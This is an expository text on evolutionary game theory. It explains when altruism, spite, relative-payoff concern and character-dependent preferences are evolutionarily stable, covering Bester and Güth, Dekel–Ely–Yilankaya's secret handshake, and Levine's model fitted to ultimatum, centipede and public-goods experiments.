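In these payoffs, the sign of k determines both whether a player's activity helps the other and whether it encourages the other to do more. Bester and Güth separate the two by extending their argument to more general payoff functions. Suppose two countries are arming against each other. Each country's weapons harm the other, but each wants more weapons when the other has more, so their actions are complements. A government that gives some weight to the other country's welfare arms less. The other government responds by arming less too, and the first country benefits.

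The same reasoning covers the remaining cases. Altruism always moves a player's action in the direction that helps her opponent. If actions are complements, he responds by moving his own action in the same direction, which helps her because the game is symmetric; if they are substitutes, he moves it the opposite way, which hurts her. So whether his response helps or hurts her depends only on whether actions are complements or substitutes.

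The general result is weaker than the one for the original payoffs. Bester and Güth prove that, among weights from 0 to 1, selfishness can be stable only if actions are substitutes, and a positive weight can be stable only if they are complements. They do not prove that a stable weight exists in every such game, or that there is only one.

### Which weights the modeller allows

Bester and Güth did not allow negative weights, so they found selfishness stable whenever k was negative. With k = −1/2, selfishness resists every altruist but not spiteful players, who have negative weights. For example, an altruist with a weight of 1/3 among selfish players earns 0.157, while the selfish players earn 0.160. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, a comment on their paper, Bolle (2000) allowed weights to be negative without limit and found that k/(2 − k) was the only stable weight, whether k was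 positive or negative.

In the same year, Alex Possajennikov extended the analysis to values of k beyond −1 and 1. The formula gives a stable weight for −2 ≤ k < 1 and for k > 2. In the second range, the weight is below −1 (for example, −3 when k = 3), so players care more about reducing the other's payoff than about raising their own.

For some other values of k, no weight is stable. If k is between 1 and 2, the formula gives a weight above 1, and two players with that weight have no equilibrium with positive actions because each always wants to outdo the other. If k is below −2, opponents respond so strongly that the condition used to derive the formula holds at an entrant's worst action instead of her best.

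The result for k above 2 also depends on whether actions can be negative. With k = 3 and m = 1, two players with the stable weight of −3 each choose 0.125 and earn 0.156. If actions can be negative, a selfish entrant earns only about 0.05 against one of these incumbents. But if actions cannot fall below zero, the two have an equilibrium in which the entrant chooses 0.5 and the incumbent chooses 0, so the entrant earns 0.25 and can invade. Strong spite is therefore a much less secure prediction than the mild altruism and spite at smaller values of k.

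A population at a stable weight can resist entrants, but stability doesn't guarantee that a population will reach that weight. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, start from a population that contains every weight from −1 to 1, in any proportions. They assume only that types with higher average material payoffs grow faster. They prove that the population converges to the weight k/(2 − k) for any nonzero k between −2/5 and 1/2.

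The proof works by eliminating weights in rounds. Against an opponent with weight v, the weight that earns the most is

k(2 + k)(1 + v) / [4 + k(2 − k)(1 + v)].

With k = 0.4, the best weight ranges from 0 against the most spiteful opponent to 0.364 against the most altruistic. A weight outside that range earns less than the nearer end of the range against every opponent, so these weights die out. Once they are gone, the best weights lie between 0.207 and 0.269, and in the next round between 0.243 and 0.253. The range keeps shrinking around the stable weight, 0.25.

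### Caring about relative payoffs

Spite can also mean wanting to do better than others. Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1997), in *Interdependent Preference Formation*, study "negatively interdependent" preferences, where people care about both their own payoff and its ratio to the group's average. In one of their games, a group shares a resource such as a fishery, and the return on each person's effort falls as the group's total effort rises. They prove that in every equilibrium, people who care about relative payoffs earn strictly more than selfish people. The result holds for any smooth utility function that increases with both a person's own payoff and the ratio, as long as no one prefers a loss to breaking even.

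Their two-player example has material payoffs of x(1 − x − y), which is Bester and Güth's formula with k = −1 and m = 1. Two selfish players each choose 1/3 and earn 0.111. If one of them maximises the square of her own payoff divided by the average payoff, she chooses about 0.41 and the selfish player reduces his choice to about 0.29. She earns 0.121 and he earns 0.086. If both players have her preferences, each chooses 0.375 and earns only 0.094. When payoffs are equal, her preferences trade off the two payoffs as a fixed weight of −1/3 on her opponent's payoff would, which is also the value of k/(2 − k) in this game.

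A shared fishery is an aggregative game, in which a player's payoff depends on her own action and on an aggregate of everyone's actions, such as the total. *Evolution of Interdependent Preferences in Aggregative Games* (1998) studies how preferences over others' payoffs evolve in such games. In *The Strategic Advantage of Negatively Interdependent Preferences*, Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi (1999) identify conditions under which people who care about relative payoffs earn more than selfish people in the same game, both for strategic substitutes and for strategic complements.

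For complements with two players, the argument is short. Suppose that a selfish player chooses a, an envious player chooses a different action b, and the selfish player earns more. Strict complementarity means that

π(a, a) + π(b, b) > π(a, b) + π(b, a).

Since a is the selfish player's best reply to b, π(a, b) is at least as large as π(b, b). It follows that π(a, a) is larger than π(b, a). Switching to a would therefore raise the envious player's payoff and make it equal to her opponent's. She would prefer that, so the original pair of actions was not an equilibrium.

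Games with strategic substitutes require further conditions, including that the game between selfish players has no asymmetric equilibrium. Koçkesen and colleagues give a counterexample in which a player who yields to an aggressor gets 5 and the aggressor gets 15, while two aggressors get 1 each. The envious player may be the one who yields, because fighting back would reduce her own payoff too much, from 5 to 1.

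The result for complements seems to contradict Bester and Güth, who found that altruism spreads in those games, but the two results rest on different comparisons. With k = 1/2, a spiteful player with a weight of −0.2 earns 0.440 against a selfish player, who earns 0.433. If these two were the whole population, the spiteful type would spread. In a large population that meets in random pairs, she earns less than the 0.444 that selfish players earn with each other, so her type declines. Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi apply their results to small populations in which everyone interacts with everyone else, while Bester and Güth assume a large population and random pairs.

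Firms can acquire such preferences on purpose. Koçkesen and colleagues show that when two firms compete by choosing quantities, an owner earns a higher profit by paying her manager partly according to the firm's profit relative to the industry average than by telling the manager to maximise profit, provided the rival knows about the contract. The manager produces more than a profit-maximiser would, and the rival produces less.

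### Why selfishness generally fails when preferences are visible

Heifetz and colleagues show that these examples are typical. They consider a game with smooth payoffs and continuous actions, together with a family of distortions of a player's material payoff, such as altruism and spite of every degree. In almost every combination of the two that has a pure equilibrium, some non-zero degree of the distortion earns more against selfish opponents than selfishness does. A population that contains every degree will therefore not become entirely selfish under any process that favours higher material payoffs. The exceptions are special cases such as k = 0, where neither player's action affects the other.

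This happens because a selfish player is at the top of her payoff curve, where the curve is flat. A small change in her own action therefore lowers her payoff by an amount proportional to the square of the change, while her opponent's response affects her payoff in proportion to its size. With k = 1/2 and m = 1, a player with a weight of 0.01 among selfish players loses about 0.000003 by doing more than is best for her, but gains about 0.00015, nearly fifty times as much, because her opponent does more too.

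The theorem does not determine whether a positive or a negative distortion will help, and the same material payoffs can support very different preferences depending on which family the modeller chooses. In their work on dynamics, Heifetz and colleagues assume instead that players care only about themselves but may overestimate or underestimate m. The population then converges to players who overestimate m by k²m/(4 − 2k − k²). With m = 1, this is 0.091 for k = 1/2 and 0.053 for k = −1/2. Optimists do more, which leads their opponents to do more when actions are complements and less when they are substitutes, and the optimists benefit in both cases.

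Stability against other preferences in the same family also does not guarantee stability against preferences outside it. In the game with k = 1/2, players who are indifferent among all outcomes could choose 0.75 against the incumbent altruists, earning the same 0.469 as the incumbents, and choose 1 with each other, earning 0.5.

The argument about small distortions also requires that a slight change in preferences changes what people do, but in a game with finitely many actions it often does not. In the running prisoner's dilemma, for example, a weight below 1/6 neither lowers a player's payoff nor changes how anyone responds to her.

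## Which pure outcomes last when any preference over outcomes can enter

Bester and Güth's entrants could differ from the incumbents only in the weight they put on the other player's payoff. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allow both entrants and incumbents to have any preferences over outcomes. Players can be altruistic, spiteful, attached to one particular action, or indifferent to what happens. Each player sees the other's type before acting.

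Two of their theorems cover games of any finite size. A pure outcome is stable if it is efficient and also a strict equilibrium in material payoffs, and no inefficient outcome is stable. In the two-convention game, A is therefore stable and B is not. In the prisoner's dilemma, the theorems show that mutual defection is unstable, but they do not determine whether mutual cooperation is stable, because it is efficient but not an equilibrium in material payoffs.

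### Why an efficient strict equilibrium resists every entrant

Let a be the action in question and E the payoff when both players choose it, which is also the efficient payoff. Suppose everyone in the population prefers to play a whatever the other player does. The proof then compares two averages.

1. Incumbents play a against everyone and earn E from each other.
2. Suppose an entrant who meets an incumbent plays something other than a with probability r. Because the equilibrium is strict, every alternative to a costs him at least some fixed amount L, so he earns at most E − rL.
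3. His deviation may also hurt the incumbent, but by no more than rK, where K is the most that an a-player can lose when an opponent switches to another action.
4. Two entrants who meet earn at most E each, because E is efficient.

If the entrants' share is ε, incumbents earn at least E − εrK on average and entrants earn at most E − (1 − ε)rL. Whatever their preferences, entrants cannot earn more on average than incumbents if ε is below L/(L + K). For convention A, L and K are both 3, so the limit is one half.

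The incumbents in this proof are stubborn, and in some games they have to be. Consider a game with three actions and these material payoffs:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Play B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Play C | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Both playing A is an efficient strict equilibrium. But if the incumbents are material maximisers, an entrant who always plays C can exploit them. They see that he will play C and choose their best reply, B. He then earns 4, while they earn 3 against each other. The same entrant earns nothing against incumbents who insist on A. The outcome is stable, though material maximisers cannot sustain it.

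The theorem assumes that both players come from the same population. In *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, Tu and Juang (2018) drew each player from a different population, as with buyers and sellers. They called an outcome efficient if nobody could gain without somebody else losing. With two populations, efficient strict equilibria are still stable. With three or more, they can be unstable, because entrants from different populations can deviate together and make up in some matches what they lose in others. Tu and Juang restored stability with a stronger condition, that no group of players can change its actions without lowering the group's total payoff.

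### The secret handshake

The economist Arthur Robson introduced the argument against inefficient outcomes in *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990). His players have fixed strategies, not preferences. Suppose a population has settled on the worse of two evolutionarily stable strategies, and a mutant appears who sends a costless signal and checks whether the opponent sends it too. Two mutants who meet both play the better strategy. Against anyone else, a mutant plays the population's usual strategy and so loses nothing. The signal is now known as the secret handshake.

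In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model the entrants' preferences do the work of the signal. Take a population in which everyone plays B in the two-convention game and earns 2, and let in a few people who are indifferent among all outcomes. One equilibrium of the enlarged population goes like this:

- Incumbents play B with one another, as before.
- An entrant who meets an incumbent plays B. The incumbent's best reply to B is still B, so she plays B as well.
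- Two entrants who meet play A.

Every choice is optimal for the person making it. Incumbents earn 2 from everybody, while entrants average 2(1 − ε) + 3ε = 2 + ε. The entrants' advantage equals their population share, ε, so it is tiny while they are rare but always positive, and it grows as they spread. Mutants who always played A, by contrast, could not spread while they were rare.

The argument does not depend on the specific payoffs. Suppose everyone plays an action a for which π(a, a) is below the efficient payoff. Entrants who are indifferent between all outcomes can play a with incumbents and the efficient strategy with each other. Incumbents of every type already play a against each other, so a must be a best reply to a for all of them. They can therefore keep playing a after the entrants arrive, and the entrants earn more than the incumbents.

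The entrants' tastes need not be unusual either. If the incumbents on convention B are material maximisers, with a threshold of 0.4, players with a threshold of 0.39 can invade. Like the incumbents, they are content to match their partner's action, whether it is A or B. They only need to be recognisably different from the incumbents, so that they can play B with incumbents and A among themselves.

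Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable in the same way. Altruists with a fixed weight of 0.2 cooperate with each other, while they and the selfish incumbents defect against one another. The altruists average 1 + 2ε and the incumbents earn 1. Playing a mixed strategy does not prevent this kind of entry. Herold and Kuzmics describe a population that plays an inefficient mixed strategy in this game, and entrants with matching preferences who are exactly indifferent against that mixture. If the incumbents cooperate half the time, they earn 1.875. The entrants can play the same mixture against incumbents and earn 3 from each other.

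Herold and Kuzmics point out that this handshake is not really secret, because the incumbents can see that they are facing a stranger. But they care only about which actions the two of them take, and the stranger is taking the usual one, so they have no reason to change theirs. To punish strangers for being strangers, an incumbent would need a preference that depends on the opponent's type.

When incumbent types treat one another differently, the proof needs a further step. Heller and Mohlin (2019) outline one in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* for games whose payoffs contain no coincidental ties. By the handshake argument, each type must play efficiently with its own kind. If two types played inefficiently with each other, either would gain by becoming slightly more common, because its members would meet their own kind more often, and the types' shares would drift away from their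 starting values.

### Faking the handshake

In Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, players who give the same signal, or handshake, can behave differently. Mutants with a handshake can therefore reach mutual cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma only temporarily. In Wiseman and Yilankaya's *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), imitators learn the handshake and defect against everyone, cooperation collapses, and a group with a new handshake arises. As mutations become extremely rare, the population spends half its time cooperating on average.

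Entrants in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's model do not face this problem. With full observability, players see each other's preferences directly instead of a sign of them, so a defector cannot pass for a cooperator. Heller and Mohlin note that in models with a fixed list of messages, incumbents who already use every message leave entrants none to recognise each other by. With observable preferences, entrants can always recognise each other by a preference type that no incumbent has, because a population has finitely many types and there are infinitely many others.

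Heller and Mohlin relaxed the assumption that nobody can lie about their preferences. In their model, players can evolve costly mental sophistication, which sometimes lets them deceive less sophisticated opponents about their preferences and intentions. Inefficient outcomes are still unstable, essentially because equally sophisticated players cannot deceive each other and can use the handshake, but efficiency is no longer enough to make an outcome stable. If the game has an action that can hold an opponent below the efficient payoff, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when the gain from deviating alone is smaller than the effective cost of deception. To calculate that cost, divide the cost of each higher level of sophistication by the probability that it fools the least sophisticated opponent, and take the lowest ratio.

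In the running prisoner's dilemma example, a player gains 0.5 by defecting against a cooperator. If the only way to deceive lowers the deceiver's payoff by 0.2 and works a quarter of the time, the ratio of that loss to the success rate is 0.8. This is more than the 0.5 gain, so cooperation survives. If the deception works half the time, the ratio falls to 0.4 and cooperation does not survive.

### Who can sustain mutual cooperation

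With no deception, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is stable, but only one class of preferences can support it. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya call this type AB1. An AB1 player is a matching player whose threshold is exactly 1. She is indifferent between her actions when her opponent is certain to cooperate, and strictly prefers to defect if there is any chance that he will defect.

Suppose everyone is AB1 and cooperates. If an entrant is certain to cooperate with an incumbent, she may cooperate or defect, so he earns at most 3 and she earns at least 3. If he defects with any positive probability, she defects and he earns at most 1. Two entrants who meet earn at most 3 each. Entrants who always cooperate with incumbents therefore never average more than the incumbents do. All other entrants average at most 1 + 2ε, where ε is the entrants' share of the population, and incumbents average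 at least 3 − 2ε, so these entrants do worse whenever ε is below one half.

Every other kind of cooperator can be invaded.

| Incumbents, all cooperating | What an entrant can do | The most he can earn from an incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation always best | Defect | 3.5 |
| Indifferent among all outcomes | Defect, while they go on cooperating | 3.5 |
| Matching, threshold α below 1 | Cooperate just often enough to satisfy them | 3.5 − 0.5α |
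| AB1 | Cooperate | 3 |

The third row covers the conditional cooperators, who looked promising because they defect against known defectors. Suppose a slightly less altruistic player, with a weight of about 0.176 and a threshold of 0.95, enters a population of altruists with a weight of 1/4 and a threshold of 0.6. When the two types meet, both could cooperate and earn 3, but there is also a mixed equilibrium in which each player makes the other indifferent. The incumbent is indifferent if the entrant cooperates with probability 0.6, and the entrant is indifferent if the incumbent cooperates with probability 0.95. The entrant, who has the higher threshold, therefore cooperates less and earns 3.06, while the incumbent earns only about 1.84. Entrants can cooperate fully among themselves and earn 3, so they do better than the incumbents whatever their share of the population.

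Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's test counts any equilibrium against the incumbents, even a mixed one when a better one is available. The case against the incumbents doesn't depend on this rule, because a different entrant leaves only a mixed equilibrium. Suppose this entrant does the opposite of his opponent, also with a threshold of 0.95. If the incumbent cooperates, the entrant wants to defect; if he defects, she wants to defect; if she defects, he wants to cooperate; and then she wants to cooperate again. Their only equilibrium is therefore the mixed one, which again gives him 3.06.

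A few AB1 players do not protect the other cooperators. An indifferent entrant can play whatever pays best against each type, earning 3 by cooperating with AB1 players and more than 3 against everyone else.

In the running dilemma, a fixed-weight altruist is AB1 only if the weight is exactly 1/6. If the lone defector gets 4 or 5 instead of 3.5, no fixed weight makes a player AB1, because anyone altruistic enough to cooperate with a cooperator is also willing to cooperate with a defector. Inequity aversion can keep cooperation stable in all three cases, but only if g, the dislike of being ahead, is exactly at the level that makes a player indifferent between cooperating and defecting against a cooperator.

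The stability of cooperation here follows from a more general result. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya prove that an efficient pure outcome is stable in any symmetric game with two actions. If the outcome is a strict equilibrium, the earlier proof applies. If not, AB1 players can support it, where A is the efficient action. Let b be the payoff from playing A against B, and c the payoff from playing B against A. If both players moved slightly away from A, each one's average payoff would change in proportion to b + c − 2π(A, A), so efficiency requires b + c to be at most 2π(A, A). Since the outcome is not a strict equilibrium, c is at least π(A, A), so b is at most π(A, A). This gives the property the argument needs, that an AB1 player who switches to B never raises the payoff of an opponent who keeps playing A.

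The guarantee does not extend to efficient mixed strategies. If the lone defector's payoff rises to 7, two players using the same strategy do best by cooperating with probability 5/6, which earns each an average of about 3.08. Mutual cooperation is now inefficient, so no pure outcome is stable. The efficient mixture is not stable either. Players who mix must be indifferent between cooperating and defecting against it, so when an entrant uses the same mixture, one of their best replies is to cooperate for certain. The entrant then earns about 3.67, more than the 3.08 the others average among themselves.

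### Is AB1 a plausible type?

A preference that works only at a threshold of exactly 1 is hard to take literally, because the slightest change in taste turns an AB1 player into a defector or into someone others can exploit. Defecting also weakly dominates cooperating under her own preferences, meaning that it is never worse for her and sometimes better. If she thought her opponent might slip once in a thousand times, she would defect.

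The first complaint has a reasonable answer, which is that selection among matching players moves toward AB1. When two matching players with different thresholds meet, they either take the same action and earn the same, or play the mixed equilibrium, in which the one with the higher threshold earns more. A higher threshold is therefore never a disadvantage in such a meeting. As players with higher thresholds replace those with lower ones, they can keep cooperating with each other, so the outcome stays the same even though preferences change.

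The worry about mistakes is harder to dismiss, but it may matter little in practice. A player with a threshold of 0.98 keeps cooperating with someone who defects up to 2% of the time. An entrant can earn at most 3.01 from her, while incumbents earn 3 from each other. This advantage formally makes the population unstable, but it is small compared with that of a defector, who earns 3.5 from unconditional cooperators. A small payoff penalty for being different could offset the entrant's advantage.

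Both answers concern players who match their opponent's action. A player who does the opposite of his opponent could also exploit that small margin, and the spread of such players would change the outcome.

In larger games, neither of the two general theorems determines whether an efficient pure outcome is stable when it is not a strict equilibrium. The outcome meets the efficiency condition, but a type that can defend it against every possible deviation may not exist.

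### The stable weight against unrestricted entrants

In Bester and Güth's game with k = 1/2 and m = 1, altruists with the stable weight of 1/3 each choose 0.75 and earn 0.469, less than the efficient payoff of 0.5. They should therefore be vulnerable to the handshake. But Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya proved their theorem for games with finitely many actions, and players here choose from a continuous scale, so the numbers below are calculated directly for this game rather than taken from the theorem.

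Entrants who are indifferent among all outcomes can invade, and so can conformists, who want to match their opponent's action as closely as possible. An incumbent altruist who faces an action x chooses 0.5 + x/3. When she meets a conformist, their actions match only at 0.75, so he plays as an incumbent would and earns 0.469. When two conformists meet, any shared action is an equilibrium, including 1, which gives them 0.5 each. If they play 1, then whatever the conformists' share of the population, they earn more on average than the incumbents, and they replace a population of altruists with the supposedly stable weight.

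These altruists are hard to exploit, more so than most conditional cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma. If an entrant commits to action x, the incumbent's reply leaves the entrant with x(1.25 − 5x/6), which is largest at x = 0.75. No entrant, whatever his preferences, can therefore earn more than 0.469 from an incumbent. The altruists' only weakness is that entrants can earn more when matched with each other.

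Bester and Güth's analysis could not reveal this weakness, because no fixed weight produces a handshake. A player with a fixed weight chooses 0.75 against an incumbent only if her weight is 1/3, which makes her an incumbent too. Since each pair of weights has a single equilibrium, she also chooses 0.75 against others with the same weight.

The spite that Bolle found in games with substitutes is no more stable. With k = −1/2, incumbents earn 0.156. Conformists again match them, but when conformists meet each other they can choose 1/3 and earn 0.167.

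Conformists can also sustain the efficient outcome once they have reached it. Suppose that k = 1/2 and everyone is a conformist who chooses 1. If an entrant chooses x, the conformist he meets also chooses x, and each earns x(1 − x/2), which is never more than 0.5. A selfish entrant chooses 0.667, and both players get 0.444. If an entrant randomises, the conformist matches his average and earns more than he does. Two entrants who meet cannot earn more than 0.5 each either, so no small group of entrants does better than the conformists. Altruists who put full weight on each other's payoffs could not sustain the efficient outcome, because they reduce their choices less than conformists do when a selfish entrant chooses less.

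## Concern that depends on the opponent's character: Levine's model

The secret handshake works against incumbents with outcome-based preferences because they care only about which actions the two players take. People often also consider the other player's character. They may do a favour for someone they think generous but refuse it to someone they think selfish. Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, modelled this with a utility function in which the weight on the other player's payoff depends on both players' characters, and estimated the function from laboratory data.

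### How the weight is built

When player i faces player j, her subjective utility is

uᵢ = πᵢ + [(aᵢ + λaⱼ) / (1 + λ)] · πⱼ.

With several opponents, she adds one such term for each. The coefficient a, between −1 and 1, describes a player's character. Levine calls players altruistic if a is positive, selfish if it is zero and spiteful if it is negative. The number λ, which is between 0 and 1 and the same for everyone, measures how much a player's concern for an opponent depends on that opponent's character.

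The weight is an average of the two players' coefficients, with the player's own counting at least as much as the opponent's. If λ is 0, the opponent's character doesn't matter and each player's weight is fixed. If λ is 1, the two coefficients count equally, so both players put the same weight on each other. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the weight strictly between −1 and 1, so every player cares more about a dollar of her own than about a dollar gained or lost by someone else.

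Two players with the same coefficient a put a weight of (a + λa)/(1 + λ) = a on each other's payoffs, whatever λ is. A population of identical players therefore behaves exactly like a population with a fixed weight a, and λ matters only when a player of another type enters.

In the running prisoner's dilemma, a player always defects if her weight is below 1/6, always cooperates if it is above 0.4, and matches her opponent's action in between. Suppose a player has a coefficient of 0.3 and λ is 0.5. Against an opponent with the same coefficient, her weight is 0.3, so she matches the opponent's action. Against someone with a coefficient of −0.3, her weight is 0.1 and she always defects. Against someone with a coefficient of 0.9, it is 0.5 and she always cooperates. Describing her preferences requires a separate utility table for each type of opponent, whereas describing an outcome-based preference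 requires only one.

### Judging people by what they do

Participants in experiments are usually anonymous, so Levine treats each player's coefficient as private information. Players know how common each coefficient is, but have to infer an opponent's coefficient from how that opponent behaves. The expected value of aⱼ therefore replaces aⱼ in the formula. This makes the game a signalling game, in which a player's action affects both the payoffs and their opponent's opinion of them, and so how the opponent will treat them.

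In the ultimatum game, each player's action signals his character. A large demand suggests that the proposer is spiteful, so even a fairly good-natured responder may reject it. The proposer knows that people who accept large demands tend to be altruists, which makes him more reluctant to take money from them if he is an altruist himself.

Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, had already proposed a model in which people return good for good and harm for harm. Rabin's players judge how they are being treated, not what kind of person is treating them. Take what player 1 expects player 2 to do as given. Her kindness to him is then

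(his payoff − his equitable payoff) / (his highest payoff − his lowest payoff),

where the highest and lowest payoffs are those her available actions could give him. The equitable payoff is halfway between the most and the least she could give him without waste, that is, without passing up an outcome that is better for one of them and no worse for the other. Her utility is her own material payoff plus a second term, which multiplies the kindness she believes he is showing her by one plus her kindness to him. If he is kind, she gains by being kind in return, and if he is unkind, she gains by being unkind.

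Suppose both players in the running dilemma expect mutual cooperation. She gives him 3 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so his equitable payoff is 1.5, and her kindness is 1/2 if she cooperates and −1/2 if she defects. His kindness to her is 1/2. Cooperating is worth 3 + 1/2 × 3/2 = 3.75 to her, and defecting is worth 3.5 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3.75, so mutual cooperation is barely an equilibrium. It would stop being one if all the material payoffs doubled, because kindness is a ratio and does not grow with the stakes. Rabin intended this because he thought people are less willing to sacrifice for fairness when they must give up more. Levine's players behave the same way at any scale, and Levine concedes that a linear formula would be unsuitable for large stakes.

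The two models also differ when a player has no choice. If a rule forces player 2 to cooperate, Rabin's player 1 sees no kindness in it and defects. Levine's player 1 learns nothing about player 2's character from forced cooperation, so she treats him as she would any stranger, or as an altruist if she already knows he is one.

Levine's approach does not require defining what is fair in each new game. It also needs only the ordinary theory of games with private information, while Rabin's utilities depend on what players believe about each other's beliefs.

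### Fitting the ultimatum game

Alvin Roth and colleagues published ultimatum experiments from four countries in 1991. Levine used only the last of the ten rounds, when players had experience of the game. He rescaled the stakes to $10 and sorted the 130 demands into three groups.

| Proposer keeps | Share of proposers | Responders who accept |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 28% | 100% |
| $6 | 52% | 82% |
| $7 | 20% | 65% |

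Levine assumes three types of player and matches them to the three demands, with altruists asking for $5, "normal" players $6 and spiteful players $7. Responders come from the same population, so each type must make up the same share of them. If only spiteful responders reject the $6 demand, 80% accept it, close to the observed 82%. The 65% who accept the $7 demand must consist of all the altruists and about 71% of the normal players.

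Since some normal players accept $3 and others reject it, they must be indifferent between the two. Accepting gives them 3 plus 7 times the weight they put on the proposer's payoff, and rejecting gives them 0, so their weight on a proposer who demands $7 must be −3/7.

A model with fixed weights cannot explain this. If λ is 0, normal players put a weight of −3/7 on everybody, including the responders they face as proposers. Demanding $6 is worth 0.8 × (6 − 4 × 3/7) = 3.43 to them, and demanding $7 is worth 0.65 × (7 − 3 × 3/7) = 3.71. They should all demand $7, but they are the players who demand $6. Players spiteful enough to reject so many offers would not make such modest demands. Levine tried several other distributions of fixed weights, and none solved the problem.

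With λ above 0, the conflict disappears. A normal responder who faces a $7 demand knows that it comes from a spiteful player and dislikes him for it, but bears much less ill will towards responders in general. Levine settles on λ = 0.45, with coefficients of −0.22 for normal players and −0.9 for spiteful ones. The ultimatum data reveal little about how altruistic the altruists are, so Levine takes their coefficient, 0.29, from another game. These numbers imply the following weights.

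| Weight placed by | On an altruist | On a normal player | On a spiteful player | On an average stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists (28%) | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| Normal players (52%) | −0.06 | −0.22 | −0.43 | −0.22 |
| Spiteful players (20%) | −0.53 | −0.69 | −0.90 | −0.69 |

The weight of −0.43 that normal players put on spiteful ones is almost exactly the required −3/7. As proposers, normal players now value a $6 demand at about 4.27 and a $7 demand at about 4.25, so they prefer the $6 demand by two cents.

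Levine shows that λ must lie between 0.22 and 0.58 and the normal coefficient between −0.30 and −0.10, and describes the choice within those ranges as somewhat arbitrary. For the altruists, any coefficient from 0.1 to 0.9 is compatible with the data.

The model also has more than one equilibrium. With the chosen values, it would be an equilibrium for every proposer to demand $7, or for every proposer to demand $8, with only spiteful responders refusing. Levine can rule out everyone demanding $5, $6, $9 or $10. The model is therefore consistent with the demands people made, but it does not uniquely predict them.

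### Taking the estimates to other games

A better test is to apply the same numbers to a different game. Levine used a centipede game that Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey studied in 1992. Two players take turns deciding whether to pass or to take 80% of a pot of money and leave the rest to the other. The pot starts at 50 cents and doubles with each pass. If nobody has taken it after four moves, player 1 gets $6.40 and player 2 gets $1.60.

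If both players were selfish and knew it, player 1 would take the money at once, but only 8% did. Among the player 2s who reached the last move, 18% passed, giving up $1.60 so that player 1 could have $5.60 more. By then player 1 has passed twice, which in Levine's account only altruists do. An altruistic player 2 therefore knows that she faces her own type, so the weight she puts on player 1's payoff equals her own coefficient. Some altruists pass and others take, so they must be indifferent between the two, which gives a coefficient of 1.60/5.60, or about 0.29.

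This step fit the one remaining number to the last move, so the earlier moves test the model. At player 1's second move, the model predicts that normal players value taking at $1.55 and passing at $1.40, so they should take while altruists pass. 25% of players passed, close to the 28% who are altruists. The model does less well at player 2's first move, where normal players should prefer passing by 9 cents but some took the money.

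Levine measures the errors by calculating how much players lost by not doing what was best for them according to the model. The average loss is about 1.5 cents per player per game, compared with 14.5 cents if everyone is assumed to be selfish. (Levine's move-by-move losses add up to nearer 2.2 cents, which hardly changes the comparison.) The loss is larger under the selfish model because 18% of opponents give money away at the end, so a selfish player should wait until the last move, but many people took the money earlier.

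Levine's estimates depart a long way from selfishness, so they might be expected to fail where the selfish model succeeds. Roth and colleagues also ran a market game, in which nine buyers bid for an object worth $10 to each of them and nothing to its seller. Within seven rounds the price always reached $9.95 or $10, as it would with selfish players. Levine shows that altruism and spite need not change this. Let a buyer's weight on the others be w, and suppose she wins with probability p by bidding x. If she wins, the seller gets x, and if she loses, the others share the full $10. Her expected utility is

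p(10 − x + wx) + (1 − p)10w = 10w + (1 − w)p(10 − x).

Because w is below 1, she ranks her bids by p(10 − x), exactly as a selfish buyer would. A low bid cannot stop the sale, so she cannot use it to help or hurt the others overall. The result shows that the model is compatible with competitive markets, but gives no reason to prefer it to the selfish model.

The model fits less closely in a public goods game that Mark Isaac and James Walker ran in 1988. Each player can keep tokens or contribute them to a common pool, and each contributed token pays each of the n players a fraction g of its value. Contributing a token costs a player 1 − g of its value and gives the others (n − 1)g in total, so she contributes if her weight on their payoffs is at least (1 − g)/((n − 1)g). Altruists put a weight of 0.13 on an average stranger's payoff, and the other types put negative weights on it.

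| Return g | Players n | Weight needed | Predicted contributions | Actual contributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 0.78 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.26 | 0% | 7% |
| 0.75 | 4 | 0.11 | 28% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.04 | 28% | 24% |

The predicted totals are close to the observed ones, but the individual choices differ. Players in the model give either everything or nothing, while most actual contributors gave only some of their tokens. The participants also played repeatedly with the same people, which the model doesn't account for, and the groups of four provide only twelve observations for each value of g.

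Levine names two experiments that the theory cannot explain. In dictator games, where one person decides how much to give another, nobody with a weight below 1 should give anything, yet many people do. In a one-shot, four-player game that John Van Huyck and colleagues designed with opportunities for both spite and altruism, hardly anyone was spiteful. Levine takes this as a sign that people retaliate for what others have done to them, and don't just respond to what those actions reveal about character.

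### Is there that much spite?

Rotemberg (2006), in *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game*, objects that Levine's estimates imply people are far nastier than they really are. Rotemberg calculates that, under these estimates, 72% of people would pay more than 25 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and 20% would pay more than 95 cents. Rotemberg argues that vandalism would then be rampant, given how limited law enforcement is.

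These amounts are too high. They should be about 22 cents for normal players and 69 cents for spiteful ones, according to the last column of the table of weights. The error may come from leaving out the division by 1 + λ, which would give 31 and 99 cents. The objection holds with either set of figures, because it is implausible that nearly three quarters of people would pay that much to hurt a stranger.

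Experiments support Rotemberg on this. In one by Charness and Rabin, 73% of participants gave up 100 units of money so that another person could gain 400. To make that choice, a person must put a weight of at least 0.25 on the other's payoff, about twice the weight that even the altruists in Levine's model put on a stranger's. The fifth of people who are spiteful in Levine's model would also prefer both players getting nothing to getting 20 themselves while the other gets 80, but almost nobody in the experiments chose that.

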